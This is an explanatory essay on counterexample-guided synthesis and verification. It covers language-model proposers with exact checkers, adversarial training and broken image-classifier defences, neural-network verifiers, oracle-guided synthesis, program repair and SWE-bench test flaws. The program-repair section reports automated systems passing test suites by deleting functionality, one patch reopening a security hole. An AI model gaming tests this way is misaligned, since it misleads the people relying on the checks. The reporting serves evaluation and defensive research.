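The next table gives the percentage of expressions that the open model gpt-oss-120b found. Each column covers 21 expressions, with one run on each. Depth is the number of stars nested inside one another, so (ab\*)\* has depth 2.

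| Examples and method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 52.4 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Single counterexamples, with retesting and reflection | 90.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| Clusters alone | 85.7 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Clusters with reflection | 85.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Clusters with retesting and reflection | 100.0 | 85.7 | 76.2 |

With only 21 runs, each success changes the success rate by almost five percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the gap between random strings and counterexamples is large, and it also appears in a bigger experiment. On expressions of depth 4, with 63 runs for each method, random strings led to the right answer in 3.2 per cent of runs, clusters alone in 23.8 per cent and the full method in 38.1 per cent. The random-string method could use up to 3,000 strings, so it did not fail for lack of examples.

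Retesting raised the success rate in every column, which suggests that old errors return and that catching them early helps. But retesting also gives the model extra attempts, which may explain some of the gain.

A stronger model reduces the need for counterexamples. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 found 71.4 per cent of depth-2 expressions from random strings and 95.2 per cent with the full method. At depth 4, it found 85.7 per cent with the full method.

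Angluin's algorithm would have solved every one of these problems in at most nine proposals, because it never needs more proposals than the target machine has states, and the machines for these expressions have at most nine. It also uses queries about whether particular strings belong to the set, which the language models could not make, and it returns a machine instead of a short expression. But it is proven to finish, while Liu and colleagues' loop stops after twelve rounds whether or not it has found the answer.

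### A check that covers only the training problems

Some studies lack an exact checker. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) uses a language model to write heuristic functions. Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as the moves a robot arm needs to rearrange stacks of blocks. A heuristic function h gives each state a number that estimates its distance from the goal. The simplest way to use h is hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower number and gets stuck if there is none.

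The researchers want an h with which hill climbing never gets stuck. They call h direct if it meets two conditions for every non-goal state s that can be reached from the start by steps that each lower h:

1. s has a successor s′ with h(s′) < h(s).
2. No successor with a lower h is a dead end, from which the goal is out of reach.

Hill climbing with such an h must reach the goal, because h decreases at every step, so no state can repeat, and there are only finitely many states. Lyapunov functions are used in the same way to prove where a system will end up.

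Gemini 3.1 Pro writes h as a Python function, and a checker follows every path along which h decreases in each training problem. If the checker finds a state with no successor that has a lower h value, it stops and returns that state, its h value and the h values of all its successors. The next prompt contains this counterexample and all earlier functions with their failures.

In one of the paper's examples, block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. An early function counts two moves for each misplaced block, subtracts 1 if the arm is holding a block, and adds 2 when it detects that blocks are in each other's way. It gives the starting state 2 × 2 = 4. If the arm picks up either block, the function detects that the block's destination is still covered and returns 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Both possible moves raise the value, so hill climbing is stuck. This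 counterexample shows that the function detects the obstruction one move too late. The final function detects it in the starting state, which gets 6, so picking up a block lowers the value to 5.

A counterexample here is always genuine, but acceptance guarantees less than in the policy and regular-expression studies. The checker covers only the training problems, and if it times out on one of them after 30 seconds, it counts the function as having passed. The loop can therefore accept a function that is not direct even on the training problems.

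In 30 runs over ten types of planning problem, the loop needed 3.4 candidates on average. The best earlier method always generates 25 candidates without feedback and keeps the one that solves the most training problems. Checking candidates took under 11 minutes per type of problem, compared with about 206 hours of processor time for the earlier method. The 900 test problems were mostly much larger than the training problems. Hill climbing with the new functions solved 623.3 of them on average. With the same language model, the earlier method solved 430 with hill climbing and 573 with a search that can backtrack.

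Pereira and colleagues describe the functions as effectively direct on the test problems because only one of 2,700 test runs got stuck. But about 830 runs timed out and might have got stuck later. Even a successful run follows only one of the decreasing paths that the property covers.

The comparison does not show how much the counterexamples contributed. The repair prompts define the property, which is missing from the first prompt, so the loop also gives the model its goal. To test the effect of feedback, the researchers ran the loop with a different message, which gave a training problem the function failed to solve and the number of states searched. The resulting functions solved 412.3 problems by hill climbing. But this message also changed the goal from satisfying the property to solving more problems with the backtracking search. With that search, the functions solved 572.7 problems,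 almost exactly as many as the earlier method. Comparing the original loop with one that defined the property but reported only "violated" would isolate the value of the counterexamples.

### When the verifier cannot supply a counterexample

Verus is a tool that proves Rust programs correct. A programmer supplies the code, a specification and a proof, which consists of extra statements that help Verus check the code. The most important are loop invariants, statements that are true before and after every pass through a loop. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the proof. If Verus accepts it, the code satisfies its specification, however the model arrived at the proof.

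In this setting, as in CEGAR, a counterexample can show that a description of the program is too loose, even when the code is correct. For example, a loop might add the numbers from 1 to n, with i as the counter and i ≤ n as the only invariant. When the loop ends, i equals n, but the invariant places no limit on the sum. The state n = 2, i = 2, sum = 7 is a counterexample to the proof, although the program can never reach it. Adding the invariant sum = i(i + 1)/2 excludes this state and completes the proof.

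Verus cannot reliably produce such states itself. In one of the paper's examples, it turned a short program into a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. ExVerus instead has the language model write a small solver query about the failed step, with simplifications such as fixing an array's length at two. For the same program, the solver then returned an array containing −1 and −1 with a supposed maximum of 0.

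A language model may write a wrong query, so the first guarantee, that counterexamples are genuine, no longer holds automatically. For errors in loop invariants, ExVerus checks each counterexample by placing its values at the start of the loop body and running Verus to confirm the failure. It passes other counterexamples to the model unchecked. A false counterexample can mislead the model and waste attempts, but it can't make Verus accept a bad proof.

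The full system then prompts the model to decide whether to strengthen or replace an invariant, and generates five repairs. For invariant errors, it prioritizes the repairs that exclude the most confirmed counterexamples. Yang and colleagues compared this system with a loop that gives the model only Verus's error messages and another that adds unchecked counterexamples and repair advice. The table shows the percentage of 146 proof tasks that each of the three completed.

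| Model | Error messages | Unchecked counterexamples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | 69.2 | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

Unchecked counterexamples slightly improved the results of three models and slightly worsened those of two. The full system was best for all five, but it also generates more candidates and chooses among them, so the content of the counterexamples does not explain all of the improvement. In a further test, ExVerus had one attempt to repair each of 187 proofs that contained a single faulty invariant. It completed 106 proofs when given ten counterexamples, only six more than when given one.

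### The model as its own checker

The simplest loop uses a language model for both roles, with one prompt to propose a solution and another to criticise it. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) tested this on planning problems with GPT-4 as both proposer and checker. This loop produced fewer correct plans than a loop with a sound external verifier.

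Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested models on three kinds of reasoning and planning problem. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 can be combined as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Such an expression can be hard to find, but a few lines of code can check it. The researchers tested separately whether models could judge a solution, write a useful criticism and make use of one. The models did poorly at all three, and when they revised their answers using their own criticism, the results were often worse than their first guesses.

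A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each proposal is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct proposal with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted proposal is correct with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If each proposal is independently correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct proposals with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then an accepted proposal is correct with probability pt/(pt + (1 − p)f). A sound checker has f = 0, so this probability is 1. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it is 0.43. If f equals t, it is p, the same as for a single guess, and if f is larger than t, it is lower than p. When the same model proposes and checks, f may be especially high for its typical mistakes, because it may misread the task the same way both times.

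Vatsa and colleagues cite this work and a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, to support their claim that a model has no internal signal that a plausible policy is wrong. But the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models reason much better and may also judge their own work better. The loops from 2025 and 2026 described here do not test whether they do, because each leaves the final decision to an external checker. Even a much better model would only make f smaller, and acceptance would still not be a proof.

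### Rejection without explanation

Stechly and colleagues also found that a model could get good results without receiving any criticism, by making many guesses and having a sound verifier pick out a correct one.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to loop invariants in C programs. A language model proposes an invariant, and the verifier Ultimate Automizer checks at the same time whether the invariant is true and whether the program meets its specification if the invariant is assumed. If both checks succeed, the program is proved correct. In one example, the specification says that x never equals 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but too weak to prove this, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is strong enough, because 700 is divisible by 7. The model receives no counterexample and does not revise its proposal.

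With a limit of 30 seconds per program and eight proposals from GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 41 programs that the verifier could not solve alone. LEMUR and Clause2Inv, two earlier systems that repair or recombine a model's proposals, solved 15 and 20 such programs with the same model. With a limit of 500 seconds, Quokka solved 3, LEMUR 2 and Clause2Inv 1, so the advantage is mainly speed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the systems also differ in their algorithms and some of their solvers.

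Wei and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the verifier timed out, and these suggest where an explanation would have helped. Only seven of the invariants were wrong, but in 19 cases the model had just repeated the statement it was supposed to help prove. A verifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't identify this mistake, so the model can make it again in all eight proposals.

Rejecting wrong proposals is enough only if a correct one turns up among the guesses. If each guess is correct with probability p = 0.2, 25 independent guesses almost always include a correct one, but with p = 0.001 they do so only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Feedback helps if it raises p. The regular-expression study gives the clearest evidence that counterexamples can do this. Replacing random strings with counterexamples raised the success rate on the hardest expressions from 3.2 to 23.8 per cent, with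 the same exact check deciding success in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also tried generating ten expressions per round and keeping the one that best fitted the known examples, but this did no better than generating one. A wrong expression can fit the known examples as well as a correct one, so the result does not show how well generating ten would do if the exact checker tested them all.

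## Image classifiers: a precise property tested by attacks that can miss

When a language model writes access policies, a sound checker makes up for the model's unreliability. Researchers trying to make image classifiers reliable have an exact specification but often lack such a checker. An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". A change too small for a person to notice can make it give the wrong label, and researchers call a picture changed in this way an adversarial example.

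### An exact property

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Let f be the classifier and x an image whose correct label is y. Then f is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every image x′ whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε.

A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the property holds.

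Anyone can check a claimed violation by comparing the two images and running the classifier on the second. Showing that no violation exists is much harder. Each value has up to 17 permitted levels, so one photograph can have 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

A very simple classifier shows why small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. The worst permitted change moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by ε(|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|). If ε is about 3 per cent of the scale and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, the total falls by about 0.96, so an image with a total of 0.9 loses its label.

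No such formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so researchers search for it. The search usually starts from a random permitted image and repeatedly moves in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within the permitted range. It can get stuck at a local maximum of the error and miss a higher one elsewhere. It can therefore answer a counterexample query but not a correctness query.

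### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this search to train the network. Write θ for the network's parameters and L(θ, x, y) for its loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training instead aims for

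min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The minimum corresponds to "there is a program" in CEGIS, and the maximum to "for all inputs". Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and search for a change to each image that makes the loss as high as possible.
2. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the loss on the changed images.

If the true maximum were small for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. But the first step finds only an approximate maximum. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, which suggests that the search usually gets near the worst case. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse cases could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46 per cent accurate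 against the strongest attacks they tried.

The violations found in training are real, as in CEGIS, but the loop doesn't rule out the networks that fail on them. It starts a new search after each small adjustment, so the network may still misclassify the same changed image, or classify it correctly and later get it wrong again.

The network also does not have to pass a test before training ends. Mądry and colleagues' finished network failed on more than half of the test images. For the rest, the search found no counterexample, which does not prove that none exists. If the loss stays high, that does not show the task is impossible, because a larger network might succeed. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only have to classify unchanged images.

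### Published defences under re-examination

A weak search does more harm in training than in a final test. Training reduces the loss on the inputs that the search finds, and it can do this either by making the network robust or by making violations harder for that search to find.

One defence, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a better search and reduced this to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 per cent accuracy against their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

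Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed, without proof, to be robust even against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven of them obscured the gradient, the slope information that a search uses to choose its direction. Misclassified images still existed, but the usual searches missed them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partially. They could not refute the claims for the other two, adversarial training and a variant of it.

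After this, authors tested their defences more carefully. By 2020 nearly all of them used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

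The table gives some results from both papers. The tests of the defences used different images and different limits on the changes, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Accuracy claimed under attack (%) | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one | 46 | 9 |
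| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |

Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect changed images. Its inventors reported a detection rate of 71.4 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues produced images that all fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors of all thirteen defences about their attacks. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The exact property made this easy, because everyone had agreed in advance what would count as a failure. The mistake was in the search for failures. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack gets past the defence, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

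Researchers can sometimes tell that a search has failed without having a better one. Athalye and colleagues advise testing the search on very large changes, where any classifier should fail. For example, if colour values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey. The classifier gives this grey a single label, so it is wrong on every image whose correct label is different. If accuracy stays high under such large changes, the search is too weak. Passing this test does not show that the search is strong enough for small changes.

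### The public leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), its CIFAR-10 list for ε = 8/255 contains 98 robust networks, published between 2018 and 2024. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the table from around 2024. The top network classified 93.27 per cent of unchanged images correctly and 71.07 per cent under attack, a large improvement on the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues measured for almost the same limit.

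The figure of 71.07 per cent is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. AutoAttack is automatic, so the RobustBench leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and includes a warning where AutoAttack may be unreliable. RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks. Adversarial training has held up much better against these attacks than most of its rivals, which is good evidence of real robustness but does not prove that a classifier is robust on any single image.

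### Verifiers that can prove robustness

A verifier can prove robustness by computing a bound that holds for all the permitted images at once. For example, suppose a tiny network takes an input x between −1 and 1, has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and gives the right label whenever the margin 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the label is always right. This bound is too low because the two neurons cannot both be 1. If the verifier splits the range at 0, one of them is always 0 in each half, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the network is right on the whole range.

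As in CEGAR, splitting removes cases that the first calculation allowed but that cannot occur. Splitting n neurons of this kind can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The best tools need fewer because they bound each neuron with sloping lines instead of fixed ranges, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools did on tasks that included image classification, aircraft control and power grids. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change.

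The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for traffic-sign classifiers, which have fewer than two million parameters, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties. The vision transformers in the competition, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, had only two or three layers, and the permitted change was 1/255.

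A heuristic search can miss many counterexamples. One set of tasks contains counterexamples hidden where standard searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses the same kind of search as adversarial training, found none.

### What a proof costs

Proofs are easier for networks trained with verification in mind. The competition report gives results for six such networks. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. "Undecided" means it ran out of time.

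| Images and permitted change | Network | Right on unchanged images (%) | Proved robust (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

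For the standard network at 8/255, robust accuracy must lie between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent, depending on the undecided images. For the leaderboard network, we know only that it is at most 71.07 per cent. The leaderboard network is right on 93 per cent of unchanged images, compared with 57 per cent for the network with proofs. Not all of this difference comes from making a network provable, because the leaderboard network also learned from 50 million additional synthetic images.

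Proved accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower proved accuracy than the standard one, but so many of its images are undecided that it may be more robust.

### Mistakes by verifiers

The competition gives ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It still recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck had none, although its developers had a language model write most of it in two months.

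A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but the competition does not require tools to supply a checkable proof when they answer that a property holds. It usually counts that answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox gives this answer when its search finds no violation, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them. On a set of image-generating networks, it accepted nine, although no other tool proved more than eight properties there. It also marked two of SobolBox's answers on that set as wrong.

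Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both results counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

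### Small pixel changes are only part of robustness

The property does not cover small camera movements, although a person would expect a classifier to still recognise a truck after one. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn black into white along a sharp edge, which changes a pixel's value by 255 when the property allows a change of at most 8. A network can therefore have the property at every test image and still fail on the shifted pictures. The property also applies only around images whose correct label is known. For a new photograph, a verifier can show that small changes do not affect the network's label, but not that the label is right.

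The choice of distance measure can also affect the results. The usual measure limits the change to each value separately, while others limit the total change. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the leaderboard and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when it counted the worst result across several measures. Mądry and colleagues had already suggested better measures of similarity as future work.

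Some of the competition's tasks use more realistic changes. In one set, a second neural network slants handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 tasks. A proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce. Another set concerns camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The specification gives each pixel the range of values it takes during the movement, but lets the pixels vary independently, so it includes images that no camera movement would produce. The best tools found six counterexamples in 100 tasks. These violate the specification, but some may be spurious because no camera movement would produce them.

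Ordinary variation can be much larger, and nobody has a formula for all the ways a stop sign can look different and still be a stop sign. One of the traffic-sign classifiers in the competition correctly classified 96.45 per cent of German signs, but only 88.17 per cent of Belgian and 81.50 per cent of Chinese signs of the same types.

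## Examples and tests in place of a specification

Someone who wants a program can often say what it should do with a given input, but can't write down a rule for all inputs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method for such cases. The synthesizer requests the correct output for one input at a time, and chooses each input so that any answer rules out at least one candidate program.

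*Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) describes the method in full and illustrates it with the task of clearing the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a word, so that 0110 becomes 0000 and 110110 becomes 110000. Examples like these are easy to give, but a formal specification needs two positions, i and j, for the left and right ends of the run, and five conditions on the bits around them. Jha's specification has a gap, because it allows j to lie to the left of i. For the input 1100, if i is the last position and j the one before it, the formula accepts 1100 as the output, although the correct output is 0000.

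### Questions that separate two programs

The user first supplies a library of operations, such as addition and bitwise AND. The candidates are all the programs without loops that use each operation in the library at most once, so there are finitely many. (A user who wants two additions puts two copies in the library.) The loop starts with one arbitrary input and its correct output. Each round then has three steps:

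1. A solver finds a program P that is right on every input answered so far.
2. The solver looks for a second program P′ that is also right on all of them, and an input x for which P(x) ≠ P′(x).
3. If it finds these, the person gives the correct output for x, and the loop returns to step 1. If not, every remaining candidate behaves exactly like P, and the loop stops.

The input x is called a distinguishing input. At least one of the two programs must give the wrong output on x, so learning the correct output always rules out one or both. The solver only has to compare the two programs to find x, whereas the verifier in CEGIS needs the specification to find a counterexample.

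Suppose the candidates are x + x, x · x and x + 2, and the first input is 2. The person answers 4, which fits all three. The solver picks x + x and x + 2, which differ on the input 0. The person answers 0, which rules out x + 2. The remaining two programs agree on 0 and 2 but differ on 3. If the person answers 6 for that input, only x + x is left, while an answer of 9 leaves only x · x.

Jha's run on the rightmost 1s uses words of five bits. The first input is 01011, and the user answers 01000. The solver finds two programs that fit, (x + 1) AND (x − 1) and (x + 1) AND x, and they differ on 00000. The correct output is 00000, which rules out the first program. The second is also wrong, but it gives the right output on the next two inputs, 00101 and 01111. It fails on 00110, which it leaves unchanged. After two more answers, on 01100 and 01010, every remaining program behaves like

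(((x − 1) OR x) + 1) AND x.

Subtracting 1 and applying OR fills in the zeros to the right of the run. Adding 1 then clears the run and everything to its right, and the final AND removes the 1 carried into the next position. The user answered seven questions, although there are 32 possible inputs.

This method can need more examples than CEGIS because it has no verifier to certify a correct program early. It has to rule out every candidate that behaves differently from the correct program, so in the worst case it needs at least as many answers as the teaching dimension of the candidate space. Jha's experiments needed few questions, and he concludes that the programs he studied have a low teaching dimension.

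The answers don't have to come from a person. Malware writers often obfuscate their code, making it deliberately hard to follow. For an analyst who wants a readable version, the obfuscated program is in principle a complete specification, but checking another program against it is practically infeasible. Running it on a single input is easy, so it can supply the answers. *Sciduction* (2012) describes a confusing loop that keeps switching between branches. In less than half a second, the tool built a four-line replacement from shifts and additions. The replacement computes 4y + y = 5y and then 8 · 5y + 5y = 45y, so the loop just multiplies y by 45.

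### A guarantee with two conditions

If the candidate space contains a correct program and every answer is right, any program that remains when the loop stops is correct. A correct program agrees with every right answer, so the loop never eliminates it. The remaining candidates all behave alike when the loop stops, and one of them is correct, so they all are. With finitely many inputs, the loop must stop because, as in Sketch, no input can come up twice.

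Suppose a shop charges 2 per item, with every third item free, and the person wants a program for the total price of x items. The candidates are again x + x and x · x. Both fit the prices for 0 and 2 items, but neither is correct, so the first condition fails. The loop queries the price of 3 items, and the person's answer, 4, rules out both candidates. The loop then correctly reports that the library is insufficient.

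But if only every tenth item is free, the price of 3 items is 6. This eliminates x · x, and the loop stops with x + x, which gives a price of 20 for ten items instead of 18. The loop never queries the price of ten items because all remaining candidates give the same price for ten. *Sciduction* describes both outcomes, a correct report of failure and a wrong program that fits every example.

Jha's version guards against the second outcome with a final check. When only one behaviour is left, somebody has to judge once whether the program as a whole is correct. A "no" doesn't need a counterexample, because there are no other candidates to try. This check catches the mistake about the tenth item, but Angluin doubted that human experts could answer this kind of question reliably.

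### Wrong answers

Suppose the person wants x · x but types 6 instead of 9 for the input 3. The loop eliminates the correct program and returns x + x. If the person types 8, the loop eliminates both programs and reports that no program fits. In the first case, Jha's final check would reject x + x, but the loop would then report that the library is insufficient, although it contains x · x. His theorem that such a report is always true holds only if the person's answers are correct.

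Slips are harder to notice because the method uses few examples. The loop queries the input 3 because the earlier answers allow either 6 or 9 as the output, so neither can contradict them. A longer list of examples would contain some redundancy. If the person had also given 16 for the input 4, no candidate would fit both answers, which would reveal the slip.

Jha and Seshia observe that formal synthesis typically assumes correct labels, while machine learning accepts some wrong ones and looks for the candidate with the lowest overall error. The loop can also be adapted to tolerate wrong answers. If at most k answers are wrong, and the loop eliminates only candidates that disagree with more than k answers, the correct program always survives. To be sure of eliminating at least one of two candidates, the loop needs answers on 2k + 1 inputs where they differ. Each answer contradicts at least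 one of the two, so one of them must disagree with at least k + 1 answers.

With k = 1, the loop could query the inputs 3, 4 and 5. The program x + x gives 6, 8 and 10, and x · x gives 9, 16 and 25. If the person answers 6, 16 and 25, the loop discards x + x, which disagrees with two answers, and keeps x · x, which disagrees with one. It recovers the correct program but needs three answers, where one would have been enough without the slip.

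This doesn't work for two programs that differ on a single input, because no other input distinguishes them. The person can answer the same question again. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that the majority of three answers is wrong is at most 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. But repetition corrects typing errors much better than misunderstandings, because someone who has forgotten that the tenth item is free will give the same wrong price every time. The value of k is also a guess, and the guarantee fails if the person makes more than k mistakes.

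### Patches that pass every test

Software developers usually record examples as tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. In automatic program repair, a collection of tests, called a test suite, takes the place of the specification. The repair system receives a program that fails at least one test and tries changes to the code, called patches, until the program passes every test.

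Three early systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, seemed to do this well. Their developers reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs, AE 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair all 24 that it attempted. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches:

| System | Patches examined | Passed all tests | Correct |
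|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches had never passed the tests and were accepted only because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, and ignored the image it produced. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

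The gap between the last two columns matters more. Of GenProg's 110 patches that did pass, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of code or making a function return early. Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test used the faulty feature, and removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. One patch removed an incorrect safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. The researchers built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to show how little the systems' more elaborate searches had achieved. Kali found correct patches for three bugs, as many as AE and one more than GenProg or RSRepair.

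The researchers also checked whether better tests would help. They repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again with the same random seeds. This resembles a counterexample-guided loop with people as the verifier. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg found no patches.

The counterexamples had eliminated the wrong patches without leading to any correct ones. The bugs may still have been fixable, because GenProg's partly random search can miss a correct patch, and its candidate space may not contain one. The candidate space of another repair system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space.

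Qi and colleagues note that the same test suites may be adequate for human developers, who know what the program is for and would not delete a feature to make a test pass.

### Language models and SWE-bench

Language models now write patches far beyond what these systems could produce, but the patches are still usually judged by running tests. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue that a user reported and the developers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that the fix was meant to satisfy and doesn't break others that passed before.

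Such a patch can still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the benchmark left out test files that the developers had not changed in their fix, and so significantly overestimated how well models did. The study also introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which a model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. These tests are distinguishing inputs, found after both patches have passed the existing tests. Someone still has to judge each difference, because the issue report may not specify which behaviour is correct.

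Tests can also reject correct patches. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests from the benchmark. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and selected 500 for a new version, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, those that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

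The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5 |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8 |
| Other | 5.1 |

In one problem of the first kind, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the description. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before the tests start. In one problem of the second kind, the developers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three although the description mentions only one.

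In its summary, OpenAI says that all the flawed problems have tests that reject correct solutions. Its detailed findings refer more cautiously to flaws in the tests, the description or both that make a problem extremely difficult or impossible. The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are especially likely. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500 in the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems.

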